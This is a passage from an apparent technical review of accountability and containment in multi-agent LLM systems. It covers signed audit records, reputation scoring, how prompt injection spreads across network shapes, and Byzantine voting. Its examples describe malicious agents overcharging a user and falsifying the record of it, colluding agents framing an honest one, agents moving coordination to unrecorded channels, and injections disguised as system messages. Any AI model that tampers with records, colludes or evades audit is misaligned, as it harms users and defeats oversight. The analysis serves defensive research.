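Suppose the user allows four agents to book a flight, and they pass the task along in three hops. The table uses short, invented hashes.

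| Step | From and to | Work done | Work left | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | User to travel agent | None | Book a flight to New York for up to $500 | None | 7c1e |
| 1 | Travel agent to flight agent | Chose the 9 a.m. flight at $420 | Reserve, pay, update calendar | 7c1e | b204 |
| 2 | Flight agent to payment agent | Reserved the seat | Pay the chosen fare, update calendar | b204 | e95a |
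| 3 | Payment agent to calendar agent | Paid the fare | Update calendar | e95a | 31fd |
| 4 | Calendar agent to user | Booking complete | None | 31fd | 88a0 |

The payment agent charges $480 instead of $420. To hide this, it changes the fare in message 1 to $480 before passing the record on. The altered message has a new hash, say 5d77, so the travel agent's signature no longer matches it. Message 2 also still contains the old hash, b204. The payment agent could change that to 5d77, but then the flight agent's signature on message 2 would fail. It would need the private keys of both the travel agent and the flight agent to make the false record pass verification.

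If the calendar agent checks the whole record, it refuses the message. If it checks only the signatures of the payment agent and the user, it misses the change, and nobody will find it without auditing the task. In both cases, the payment agent has already charged the card.

Two agents could have broken the record. The payment agent may have altered the fare, or the calendar agent may have received a correct record and altered it to discredit the payment agent. An auditor who didn't watch the exchange can't tell these cases apart, so the protocol assigns blame to the link between the two agents. It clears the travel and flight agents, because an honest payment agent would have refused a record that was already broken.

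The auditor can still recover the true fare from the flight agent's copy of message 1, which has a valid signature. The user's bank statement would then show the overcharge and suggest that the payment agent was responsible, but that evidence comes from outside the protocol.

Laws and colleagues expect repeated incidents to help identify the agent at fault. If the payment agent tampers with three tasks and hands each to a different agent, it appears in three flagged links while each of the others appears in one. This works only if agents hand tasks to different agents over time. If the payment agent always handed over to the same calendar agent, both would appear in the same flagged links, and the flags couldn't show which one was at fault.

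### What the proofs guarantee

The main theorem is that, as long as the signatures and hashes are secure, an attacker has a negligible chance of getting the auditor to accept a message that an honest agent never signed, or of replacing the message recorded just before an honest agent's own.

By another theorem, if the auditor holds two different messages that the same agent signed for the same step of one task, that agent is malicious, because an honest agent handles each step only once. For example, the flight agent might send one version of the booking to the payment agent and another to a competitor. The protocol can't prevent this, but the signed messages prove it once both versions reach honest participants.

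Another theorem covers tasks that never finish. The auditor asks every agent for the longest record it has seen and blames the last sender and the intended receiver. The proof that at least one of them is malicious assumes that messages between honest agents always arrive and that honest agents always answer in time. A cloud outage could break either assumption, and the auditor would then accuse two honest companies.

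None of these results proves that an entry is true. If the travel agent had written $480 in message 1 from the start, every signature and hash would still verify. The protocol also can't distinguish a dishonest company from one whose agent followed a prompt injection, because both sign the harmful message with a valid key.

### How well the auditor finds the culprit

For attacks that follow the protocol, the auditor gives the record to a language model (gpt-6.1-sol), which reads what each agent received, did and passed on, then labels one agent as malicious.

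Laws and colleagues measured recall, the share of cases in which the auditor named the culprit, alone or with others. They also measured precision, which is 100% if the auditor names only the culprit, 50% if it names the culprit and one other agent, and 0% if it misses the culprit.

| How the attack came to light | Number of attacks | Agents named | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
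| Signature and hash checks | 4 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Language model | 9 | 1 | 97% | 97% |
| All attacks | 13 | 1 or 2 | 98% | 83% |

The overall precision is therefore only 83% mostly because of the links with two suspects, not because of the language model's mistakes. The model did worst on attacks that corrupted an intermediate result, finding the culprit in 83% of them.

How often the culprit is found depends heavily on the prompt. The researchers compared theirs with one adapted from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for finding the agent behind a failed task. Across seven attacks, the adapted prompt averaged 64% recall and the new one 96%. When an agent stole another's stored tasks, the adapted prompt found the culprit in only 14% of cases. Its instruction is to find the agent responsible for a wrong answer, and a theft can leave the answer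 correct. The new prompt lists the attacker's possible goals, including learning confidential information. An attack whose goal is not on the list might be missed for the same reason.

The protocol adds little delay. Signing and checking took milliseconds, while a clean task with gpt-6.1-sol took about 45 seconds. If 20 agents formed a chain and each checked the full record, they would verify 210 signatures in total, which is still little work compared with 20 agents' calls to a language model. An audit by the language model took about three seconds.

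### Tasks that fail without an attacker

The 98% applies only to tasks in which an attack took place. The prompt includes the statement that "exactly one agent in the conversation is an adversary" and requires the model to choose one even if none is obviously malicious. A model that followed these instructions would accuse an honest agent after every clean run, but Laws and colleagues did not report how often the auditor does this.

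They justify the instruction by saying that users would request an audit only when they suspected something, such as a wrong answer or an unusually high bill. But honest agents also make mistakes. Suppose an attacker spoils ten of 1,000 tasks, and the team gets 9% of the others wrong, as it did with gpt-6.1-sol in the clean runs. If users sent the auditor the record of every wrong answer, it would receive about 99. It would name the culprit in about ten and an honest agent in the other 89, so roughly nine in ten accusations would be false.

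Allowing the model to answer "nobody" may not fix this. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) gave language models simulated robot accidents for which no one was to blame. The models named a culprit in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Du and Chen used Qwen2.5-72B, a much older model than gpt-6.1-sol, so newer models may do better. Laws and colleagues could have made a first estimate by auditing the clean runs they already had from their speed tests.

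Until someone measures the false alarms, the auditor's choice is a reason to investigate an agent but not to exclude it. The signature and hash checks are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the assumption that an attack occurred.

### When several agents share the blame

An auditor that must name one agent can also assign blame wrongly when several contributed to the harm. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed task may have several plausible explanations, each pointing to a different step. Suppose the travel agent writes an ambiguous date, the flight agent misinterprets it and the payment agent skips a required check of the booking. Any of the three could have prevented the mistake. In Du and Chen's simulated teams, between 95% and 98% of harmful incidents had more than one responsible agent, partly because one agent in each team had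 a duty to catch the others' errors.

Du and Chen therefore calculate a degree of responsibility for each agent, using a formula from the philosophy of causation:

responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for this agent's action to make the difference. If the flight agent and the hotel agent each send a cancellation, and either message alone would have cancelled the trip, then removing one message changes the outcome only if the other is also removed. So *k* = 1, and each agent has a responsibility of 1/2. If only the flight agent had sent a cancellation, its responsibility would be 1.

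An agent can also cause harm without breaking a rule. For example, a malicious hotel agent could cancel the whole trip whenever the flight agent reports a delay. The flight agent's honest report then becomes a cause of the cancellation, and the signed record confirms it. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents in which an attacker with valid keys manipulated events like this. Their system identified the innocent agent as a full cause every time but never found it culpable, because that also required proof that the agent had broken a duty registered in advance.

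This is fairer than naming one culprit, but it requires more preparation. Someone has to write down each agent's duties. When Du and Chen changed only those duties, the verdict on who was culpable flipped in 69.8% of cases. The system also has to rerun the incident to see what would have happened otherwise. The rerun can be exact only if the operators can reproduce every model's behaviour, which they can't do with a model rented from a provider. The method has so far worked only in simulations.

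### Colluding agents and dishonest users

Laws and colleagues assume that malicious agents do not cooperate. If the travel and flight agents cooperated, the travel agent could sign a new version of message 1 with a fare of $480, and the flight agent could build message 2 on it. Every check would pass, because only those two agents had the original message. An honest agent between the colluders prevents this. For example, if the travel agent colluded with the payment agent, the honest flight agent's message would still contain the hash of the original fare.

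Colluders could also frame an honest agent. In one task, the travel agent sends the flight agent a badly signed message, which the flight agent has to refuse. In another, the payment agent falsely claims that the flight agent's signature failed. The flight agent now appears in two flagged links, while each colluder appears in one, so a rule that blames the agent with the most flags would blame the flight agent.

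Agents can also communicate outside the record. When Du and Chen made simulated agents move 31% of their coordination to unrecorded channels, about 16% of the responsibility became invisible to the auditor. The auditor did not blame innocent agents more often as a result, but it missed part of what the guilty agents had done.

Laws and colleagues also assume that users are honest. A user who wanted a refund could deny receiving the ticket, and the calendar agent could show that it had signed the final message but not that the message arrived. A signed receipt would help, but a dishonest user could refuse to send one.

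### How much of the centre has returned

The agents in this design choose their own partners and send their messages directly, but they all depend on a few shared parts.

| Shared part | What its operator could do if dishonest | How agents could depend on it less |
|---|---|---|
| Repository of public keys | Publish a false key and forge messages in any agent's name | Compare several copies, or use DIDs on the agents' own domains |
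| Auditor's signature and hash checks | Very little, because anyone with the record and the keys can repeat them | Run the checks themselves |
| Auditor's judgement by language model | Blame an agent of its choice | Ask several auditors that use different models |
| List of allowed agents | Keep a competitor out of the task | Let users write their own lists |

The key repository is the most serious dependence, because every proof assumes that it links each key to the right agent. The list of allowed agents can also create a dependence, even though each user signs her own. A user who wants a flight is unlikely to know which payment agents are trustworthy, so she would probably accept a list from a travel platform, which would then decide which agents get the work.

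The auditor can recover much of the information a hub would have about a task, but only afterwards, so it can't block the $480 charge as a gateway could. It doesn't need to handle every task, so an attacker who disabled it would not stop the agents from working. As evidence, the signed record is better than a log written by a hub alone, because a dishonest hub can falsify its log but can't forge the agents' signatures. A hub could adopt the same protocol and have both the evidence and the power to intervene.

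The design gives up some privacy in return. Each agent receives everything earlier agents wrote, so the calendar agent learns the fare even though it needs only the time of the flight. The auditor also sees the complete record.

### Scores from a trusted judge

Instead of investigating each failure, a system can give every agent a score and rely less on those that score badly. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested this with teams of five agents, three of them malicious. Each agent starts with a score such as 0.5. After every question, a language model acting as judge rates the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed. The system then updates the score:

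new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × rating)

The learning rate η controls how quickly scores change. With η = 0.5, the score of an agent that contributed 0.4 to a completely wrong answer would fall from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. A coordinator gives less weight to agents with low scores when combining answers.

On a set of school maths problems, the scores raised one team's accuracy from 65% to 75.5%, although simple majority voting did better. The scoring also needs a good judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced theirs with a much weaker model, accuracy on the same problems fell by 54%. They acknowledge that giving the task directly to a sufficiently strong judge might be better.

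An attacker can exploit the scores by behaving well at first. Suppose η is 0.5 and an agent's contribution is 0.2 each time. Eight good answers would raise its score from 0.5 to the maximum of 1. It could then contribute to six completely wrong answers and still have a score above 0.5. The malicious agents in the tests followed simple instructions to mislead, so the tests don't show how the system would cope with an agent that builds up its score first.

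Credibility scoring is also a client-server method because one trusted coordinator combines the agents' answers and one judge sets their scores, even if the agents talk to each other freely.

### Reputation among peers

Peers can build reputations from each other's ratings instead, but a Sybil attacker can use its fake identities to praise its own agents and criticise competitors. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) also describes "whitewashing", in which a participant with a bad record abandons its identity and returns under a new one. If new identities are easy to get, peers have to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones. Whitewashing would also let an agent shed the flagged links that Laws and colleagues hope to count, unless the key repository made new identities hard to get.

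Counting how often agents use each other is no better. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a group of five to ten fake agents that mostly called one another and were slightly slower and riskier than average. Of the four rankings tested, the one based only on usage gave this group the most weight. A ranking that also considered competence gave it much less, but it requires someone to measure competence.

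A single score can also mislead when the tasks differ. *AgentReputation* (2026) argues that an agent's success at finding software bugs should not count as evidence that it can audit security. Similarly, a hundred correct flight reservations are weak evidence that an agent should handle payments.

Payments are harder to fake than ratings because they cost money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million, from 16 blockchains. It rates a provider by following payments outwards from the buyer's trusted partners. One of its methods calculates the maximum flow, the largest amount that could pass along these links to the provider without exceeding any link's limit. A thousand fake customers that pay only each other add nothing to this flow. To gain a rating, the attacker has to form links with participants the buyer already trusts.

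One rating method works without a central judge, but it needs a public record of who paid whom, which many companies would not want to publish. In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation cost the equivalent of 20% of everything those buyers had spent. This made the ratings about 23 times as hard to manipulate as those from a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose.

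The protection also depends on how much buyers spend. The average payment in the data was about nine cents. If the 20% applied to a single buyer who had spent $50, an attacker could manipulate her ratings for $10, and would profit if she then trusted the attacker's agent with a $420 fare.

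## How failures spread, and what contains them

Audits and reputation scores help users avoid a bad agent in later tasks. During a task, the harm from a failure depends on how many other agents it reaches. Containment means keeping that number small. The failure may be a compromise, in which an attacker controls an agent, or an outage, in which an agent stops responding. A hub can filter out a compromise that starts elsewhere, but if the hub itself fails, the failure affects every agent that depends on it.

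### A simple model of spread

Suppose a prompt injection has taken over one agent in a network of 20. Each link has one chance to pass the compromise on, and does so with probability *p* = 0.3.

In a star, an outer agent can reach the others only through the hub. The hub falls with probability *p*, and each of the other 18 outer agents falls with probability *p*², because the compromise has to cross two links. Counting the first agent, the expected number of compromised agents is:

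1 + *p* + 18*p*² = 1 + 0.3 + 1.62 ≈ 2.9

If the compromise starts at the hub, every other agent is one link away, and the expected number of compromised agents rises to 1 + 19*p* = 6.7. In a full mesh, the expected number is nearly 20 wherever the compromise starts. The first agent compromises 5.7 others on average, and each of those then tries to compromise the rest. An agent with 19 compromised neighbours remains uncompromised only about 0.1% of the time.

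The mesh does badly because it has so many links. A ring, in which each agent has two neighbours, also has no hub, but its expected number is only 1.9. The drawback is that a message may need ten hops to reach the far side of the ring.

If a filter at the hub catches 90% of harmful messages coming in and 90% of those going out, the probability that each link passes the compromise falls from 0.3 to 0.03.

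| Where the compromise starts | Expected number compromised, no filter | With a 90% filter |
|---|---|---|
| Outer agent in a star | 2.9 | 1.05 |
| Hub, with the filter running outside it | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Hub, with a filter the attacker can switch off | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Any agent in a full mesh, if every agent filters what it receives | 19.96 | Below 2.2 |
| Any agent in a ring, if every agent filters what it receives | 1.9 | 1.06 |

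The star needs only one filter, while the mesh needs 20 to achieve a similar result, and the companies that run the agents have to maintain those separately.

These numbers depend on assumptions that may not hold for real agents. Agents usually exchange more than one message. If each link had three chances to pass the compromise on, the expected number of compromised agents when the attack starts at an outer agent in the unfiltered star would rise from 2.9 to 9.4. The filter's mistakes may also be related, because wording that gets past it once will probably get past it again. If every message that passed the first check also passed the second, the 1.05 in the table would rise to 1.19.

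The model also treats all agents as equally important, although a compromised payment agent can do more harm than a compromised calendar agent. Its biggest omission is honest agents' ability to correct each other. An extra neighbour only adds danger in the model, even though in practice that neighbour might notice a mistake.

### Planted errors in real frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a more detailed model to real teams of agents. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions, then recorded which agents came to rely on it. In their model, *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the error by round *t*:

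*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

Here β is the chance that an agent with the error passes it to a reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads.

| Shape | Passed on per link (β) | Dropped per round (δ) | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0% | 100% |
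| Full mesh | 0.37 | 2.5% | 98% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.5% | 92% |

The value of *p* therefore depends on the network's shape. A link in the mesh passed the error on about half as often as a link in the star, but the mesh had so many links that the error still reached almost every agent. Having few links also protects less than it appeared to in the ring. At the chain's rate of 0.92 per link, an error has a 43% chance of crossing ten links in a row.

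The agents rarely dropped the error once they had adopted it. In five of the six software frameworks tested, it eventually reached every agent, even in some teams with a reviewer.

Where an error started affected its spread more than the shape of the network did. In LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks with a star structure, an error planted at the hub reached all agents, while one planted at an outer agent reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The gap is much wider than in the simple model, where the hub's reach is only 2.3 times that of an outer agent. A likely reason is that outer agents treat the hub's messages as instructions, while the hub treats theirs as reports to assess.

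A false claim disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix corrupted the final result in 98% to 100% of LangGraph's tasks but only 32% to 52% of CrewAI's. Two systems with the same structure can therefore differ greatly in how well they contain an attack, depending on how their software passes messages on.

### Why a filter also needs correction

In Xie and colleagues' model, an error grows at first if βρ > δ, where ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the links can amplify the error. For 20 agents, ρ is √19 (about 4.4) in a star and 19 in a full mesh.

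Suppose each link passes the error on with probability 0.3 per round and agents drop it in 2.5% of rounds, the highest rate in the table. For the error to become less common, a filter would have to catch about 98% of the harmful messages in the star and 99.6% in the mesh. A filter that caught 90% would only slow the spread. The researchers describe the condition as a rough guide, not a calibrated prediction, but it suggests that agents need to correct errors as well as block them.

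Their own defence does both. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If it finds a contradiction, it blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. Averaged over three frameworks, this kept the error out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how many claims it verified. When agents only reviewed their own messages, the figure was 32%. In a separate test, removing the power to block or return messages cut the success rate to 3%, although the system still looked for errors.

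Two rival defences kept the error out in 79% and 76% of runs, but only 11% and 16% of runs produced a usable result without the error. Both also blocked much of the legitimate work. The researchers' defence avoided this, but used 21,000 to 58,000 tokens per usable result, compared with about 13,000 for self-review. Their defence leaves the links between agents unchanged, so a mesh could use it too, but it relies on a single record of confirmed claims, which would give the mesh a central component.

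### Why experiments disagree about the hub

In 2024, Huang and colleagues noted that agents in a team can produce misleading output without their peers noticing. More recent experiments compare network shapes directly, and two of them gave opposite results on whether a hub helps.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hid one malicious agent at a random position in teams built on GPT-4o-mini in *Who's the Mole?*, an earlier study by the same group. The agent had to mislead the others while appearing helpful. For example, it might present an invented claim as accepted fact or gradually turn the discussion to a different question. The table gives the share of programming problems each team solved.

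| Team | No attack | Invented facts | Changed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers who discuss and vote | 84% | 55% | 51% |
| Coordinator with workers | 72% | 61% | 56% |
| Layers of agents | 76% | 66% | 62% |

The peers did best without an attacker and worst with one, but not on every task. They stayed ahead on multiple-choice questions, where an agent that argued for inferior answers cut their score from 85% to 73% and the coordinated team's from 76% to 62%. Each result comes from 100 questions and has a margin of error of a few points, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

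Chen, Zhen and colleagues (*MedSentry*, 2025) found that teams of peers resisted a malicious agent better than teams with a leader or a shared pool of information. They gave teams of five GPT-4o agents harmful medical requests and replaced one agent with a malicious one that invented citations and evidence. A language model rated how safe the output was. For the first 100 tokens of each answer, the rating fell by 2.6% among peers, 6.0% in a team with a leader, and 8.7% when all agents shared one pool of information. After three rounds of discussion, the drop with a leader grew to 17.2%, while the drop among peers stayed at 2% to 3%.

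The gap was smaller for complete answers after one round. The peers' rating fell by 2.7%. The paper gives a drop of 3.6% for the team with a leader, but averaging the two scores behind that figure gives a drop of 5.0%.

The studies probably conflict partly because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues rated the leader's verdict when the agents had a leader, and the whole conversation when they were peers. If four of five peers object to a dangerous prescription, their messages make the conversation look safer, even though the fifth has recommended it. In a programming task, one false premise can make the program fail if the other agents accept it. So peers may look robust when a score covers everyone's messages, and fragile when they have to produce one correct result. Testing this would require scoring the same final decision in both designs.

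Averages over random positions also obscure the most important case for a client-server design, in which the attacker takes over the coordinator. Xie and colleagues warn that this could make their coordinated team highly vulnerable, but they did not report the case separately. The later hub experiments support the warning.

Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard, the anomaly detector described earlier, by compromising three agents at once in chain, tree, star and random networks. Without a defence, the star was the most vulnerable in three of six tests, and the tree was the least vulnerable in four. One kind of prompt injection succeeded 50% of the time in the star and 33% in the tree. None of the networks was a full mesh, so these tests can't show whether a star is safer than a full mesh.

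Cutting off suspicious agents reduced the star's figure from 50% to 22%. But the system always isolated the three agents that looked most unusual, and the researchers had compromised exactly three. An operator wouldn't know how many agents were compromised. Isolation is also a poor remedy when the suspicious agent is the hub of a star, because removing the hub removes every link.

An attacker can also tailor an attack to the network's shape. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) planted instructions where an outward-facing agent would read them, and worded them so that other agents would pass them on to one with more powerful tools. These attacks succeeded 40% to 78% of the time across three frameworks and five network shapes. An agent that never reads the web is therefore still exposed if it trusts an agent that does.

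### Ordinary mistakes and the figure of 17.2

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with no attacker present, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its measure of "error amplification" was 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator, 5.1 for teams that also had direct links between workers, 7.8 for teams of peers, and 17.2 for agents that worked alone and had their answers joined together without checking.

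These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. They don't mean that peers made nearly eight times as many mistakes as a single agent. The rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification no longer predicted team performance.

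*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a hub might reduce mistakes. Suppose *n* agents each do one part of a task and err independently with probability *p*, and one surviving error spoils the result. If a hub catches a share *d* of the errors, the chance of failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

If each of five agents errs 2% of the time, the team fails 9.6% of the time without a check. A hub that catches 75% of errors cuts this to 2.5%.

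The paper presents its theorem alongside measurements by Kim and colleagues, in which independent agents had 3.9 times the amplification of teams with an orchestrator. But the theorem also implies that a team of *n* agents can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most four agents, so the amplification of 17.2 for independent agents can't be the ratio that the theorem describes. The measurements therefore don't confirm the formula, though it still shows what a good checker could achieve.

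Neither design consistently performed better on the tasks themselves. Teams with an orchestrator did better than peers at financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, and slightly better at fixing software. Peers did better at web browsing, office tasks and planning, although a single agent beat both kinds of team at planning. These results support adding a check where a task has separable parts, but not using a hub for every task.

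### When the hub goes down

If all the agents depend on one part, its failure can affect them all without spreading from one agent to another. Engineers call such a part a single point of failure. To see how much this matters, suppose a trip needs four roles (flight, hotel, payment and calendar), with two interchangeable agents for each. Every agent works 99% of the time, and failures are independent. Both agents for a role are down 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, so each role is available 99.99% of the time.

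| Arrangement | Calculation | Whole system available | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hub | 0.9999⁴ | 99.96% | 3.5 hours |
| One hub | 0.99 × 0.9999⁴ | 98.96% | 91 hours |
| Two interchangeable hubs | 0.9999⁵ | 99.95% | 4.4 hours |

With one hub, the system is available at most 99% of the time, however many flight agents it has. A second hub removes almost all of the difference. So availability is a strong argument against a single hub, but only a weak one against client-server designs in general.

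The second hub needs a record of what the first was doing. Without a record of the payment, it may charge the user again when it takes over. The same can happen if the connection between the hubs breaks and each operates as if the other had failed. A common safeguard is to give each payment a fixed identifier, so that the payment agent charges only once even if it receives the request several times.

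The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is often untrue. If all the agents and hubs use one model provider that is down 0.5% of the time, availability falls to 99.46% without a hub and 99.45% with two hubs. The shared provider then causes most of the downtime in both designs. A peer-to-peer network can therefore have a single point of failure that doesn't appear in a diagram of its links.

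The effect of a hub outage depends on the hub's role. If a directory fails, agents can't find new partners but can still use addresses they have saved. If a login provider fails, agents lose access as their tokens expire. If an orchestrator fails, agents may be able to finish their current steps, but nothing assigns the next ones.

Agents can also spread an outage by trying to recover from it. Suppose the payment agent is overloaded, and the flight agent tries each request three times before giving up. The travel agent does the same with the flight agent, and so does the user's app with the travel agent. One booking then sends up to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the already overloaded payment agent. Longer pauses between attempts help, as does letting only one agent in the chain retry. A hub can enforce such a rule for every agent, while peers have to agree on it.

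### Tasks that never end

Agents can fail to finish a task even when they are all running. Suppose a flight is late and the flight agent asks the hotel agent to hold the room. The hotel agent asks a taxi agent for the new arrival time, and the taxi agent asks the flight agent. If the flight agent treats this as a new request and contacts the hotel agent again, the loop can continue indefinitely.

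In A2A, each handover can open a new task with a new identifier, so all three agents may miss the repetition. A malicious agent can cause this waste deliberately, as in the cost-inflation attacks by Laws and colleagues.

A deadlock is the opposite problem, in which no agent acts. The payment agent might refuse to charge the card without a ticket number, while the flight agent refuses to issue a ticket before payment. Each rule is sensible, but together they leave both agents waiting forever. Lotfi and colleagues found with A2ABREAK that a chain of agents waiting for authorisation can deadlock, and that A2A doesn't require a timeout that would end the wait. If a user ignores the request to approve a $420 fare, her travel agent, the flight agent and the payment agent could all keep their tasks open.

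A hop limit stops circular delegation. The first agent attaches a number to the task, each agent that passes it on lowers the number by one, and an agent that receives zero must not delegate further. This limits how many times a task can be passed along, but not how many agents each agent can delegate to. If every agent hands work to three others, a limit of five hops still allows 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 handovers. A budget for the whole task can limit this branching too, although peers have to divide it among themselves. Agents should also sign the hop limit, or a malicious agent can raise it.

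Another option is to send a list of the agents that have already handled the task. The flight agent would find its own name on it and refuse the request. But it would also refuse legitimate follow-up requests, such as a question about baggage after the booking, unless the list recorded what each agent had done.

Hop limits don't resolve a deadlock, because the agents are waiting rather than delegating. Deadlines do, but the agents need to coordinate them. Suppose the travel agent and the flight agent each wait up to 60 seconds for a reply. The flight agent may spend ten seconds on its own work before it contacts the payment agent, so the payment could succeed after the travel agent has told the user that the booking failed. A safer approach is for the user's app to set one deadline for the task and for each agent to give the next a slightly earlier one. The agents' clocks must roughly agree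 for this to work.

When time runs out, the agents have to cancel unfinished work. In a star, the orchestrator can send a cancellation to every worker. In a peer-to-peer chain, each agent has to pass the cancellation to the next, so one unresponsive agent can leave every agent after it working. Workers in a star can also keep working if the orchestrator crashes before cancelling their tasks. They can guard against this by stopping if the orchestrator doesn't regularly confirm that it still needs their results.

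Cancellation can also arrive too late, and stopping a task doesn't return money that an agent has already spent. The agents need a way to undo completed steps, such as getting the fare refunded and releasing the hotel room. *From Spark to Fire* cites earlier work on a system called SagaLLM, in which parallel bookings conflicted after a flight cancellation because the agents had no way to roll back steps or check the overall state. An orchestrator is well placed to keep a list of completed steps and reverse them. Peers can do the same if each stores an undo action for its own step, but the trip may stay half-cancelled if one of them is offline.

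### Voting among peers

Peers can avoid depending on one decision-maker by voting. Suppose several agents from different companies must decide whether a traveller gets a $420 refund. A faulty agent may crash, vote wrongly, or tell different peers different things. Computer scientists call such arbitrary behaviour a Byzantine fault. A group generally needs at least 3*f* + 1 agents to tolerate *f* agents with such faults.

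A group of three agents is too small to tolerate one malicious member. Suppose A and B are honest but disagree about a refund, with A in favour and B against, and C is malicious. C tells A that it supports the refund and tells B that it opposes it. If the connection between A and B is slow, neither can tell whether the other has crashed, so each must eventually decide without the other's vote. A counts two votes for the refund and approves it, while B counts two votes against and refuses it.

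With four members, each can wait for three matching votes. Any two sets of three must share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. An honest member votes only one way, so one set can't approve the refund while the other refuses it. In general, a group of *n* can wait for only *n* − *f* votes, because *f* members may never answer. Two sets of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members. To guarantee that one of these is honest, *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. A group of 20 can therefore tolerate six faulty members.

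Fewer members are enough if they sign their votes and messages always arrive within a known time, but the internet doesn't guarantee delivery times.

Voting also takes many messages. If every member sends its vote to every other, one round takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, or 12 for four agents and 380 for 20. Many protocols need two such rounds, or 760 messages for 20 agents. A hub could collect 19 votes and announce the result in 38 messages.

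Sending messages takes little compute, but repeated calls to a language model take much more. In *Who's the Mole?*, peers used about 6,500 tokens on a typical multiple-choice question, compared with 1,800 for the coordinated team. An agent that deliberately prolonged the discussion raised the peers' token use by 68% and the coordinated team's by 33%. Peers don't always have the higher overhead, though. Kim and colleagues measured 263% for peers and 285% for teams with an orchestrator, relative to a single agent. The difference between the two designs depends largely on how many rounds of discussion each uses.

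Many voting protocols choose a leader to propose an answer, and a malicious leader can delay the group until the others replace it. DecentLLMs, a design for teams of language-model agents, removes this role. Several worker agents produce answers at the same time, and separate evaluator agents score them. The system combines the scores in a way that limits the influence of malicious evaluators. The group can also choose the best of several answers instead of accepting or rejecting one, though this still depends on the evaluators recognising a good answer.

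A vote can ensure that honest agents reach the same decision, but not that the decision is right. Under the 3*f* + 1 rule, a group of four agents can tolerate only one that behaves wrongly, whatever the cause. If all four are copies of one model and read the same web page, one prompt injection could compromise them all.

Ordinary mistakes can coincide in the same way. Suppose five agents each answer wrongly 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If half of each agent's mistakes come from a weakness that all five share, the majority is wrong 5.1% of the time. Adding more agents with the same weakness would not bring this below 5%.

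Using models from different developers helps if their mistakes differ. Neither *MedSentry* nor *Who's the Mole?* tested this when comparing team structures, because every agent in a team used the same model. Different models can also share a source of error. If the airline's database lists the wrong fare, five models that consult it may all agree on the wrong refund. Checking the traveller's receipt would then help more than adding a sixth model.

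## Risks that remain under either design

The choice between a hub and peers affects who can monitor agents and how far a failure spreads, but some risks exist under both designs. Agents send each other natural language, which a model has to interpret, and this exposes them to prompt injection. Each agent hides its internal workings from the others, so outsiders can't verify its conduct. An agent also usually acts with authority that someone else lent it, such as a user's permission to spend $500, which can be misused.

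### Language that a model has to interpret

A traditional booking program accepts fixed fields, such as a date and two airport codes, and rejects a command typed into the date field. An A2A agent can receive free text, which its model interprets. The model can't simply ignore outside instructions, because a delegated task is itself one. "Book the 9 a.m. flight" and "send me the passenger's passport number" are both plain requests, and a model may follow either.

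An injection can also spread from one agent to another. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) studied attackers who control some of the text that agents read, but none of the agents. Attacks that passed from agent to agent succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 44% for one attack hidden in an external service's response. Some of the messages between agents were formatted like system messages so that the receiver would trust them. Others were long enough to push the operator's instructions out of the context window, which is the amount of text a model can consider at once. A filter that checks only input from outside the system does not inspect these messages.

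Agents can receive illegitimate requests under either design. A hub or the receiving peers could inspect messages, but neither arrangement removes the risk, because the inspector has to decide from a message's wording whether the request is legitimate.

Some agents do resist manipulation. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester tried to make an agent post a fake system update containing hidden instructions for other agents. He encoded the instructions, put them in an image and claimed to be running an authorised security test. The agent refused more than 14 variations. This is encouraging, but an attack that works on 19% of attempts would still fail 14 times in a row about 5% of the time. The test also did not cover whether other agents would have obeyed the message.

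The risk falls when agents exchange less free text. Kong and colleagues recommend extracting the key facts from another agent's message instead of copying the whole message into the model's input. A field that accepts only a dollar amount cannot contain an instruction, although it can still contain a false fare. Fixed fields work well for routine bookings but less well for unusual requests, which are a main reason to use a language model.

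### What the other agent does with a task

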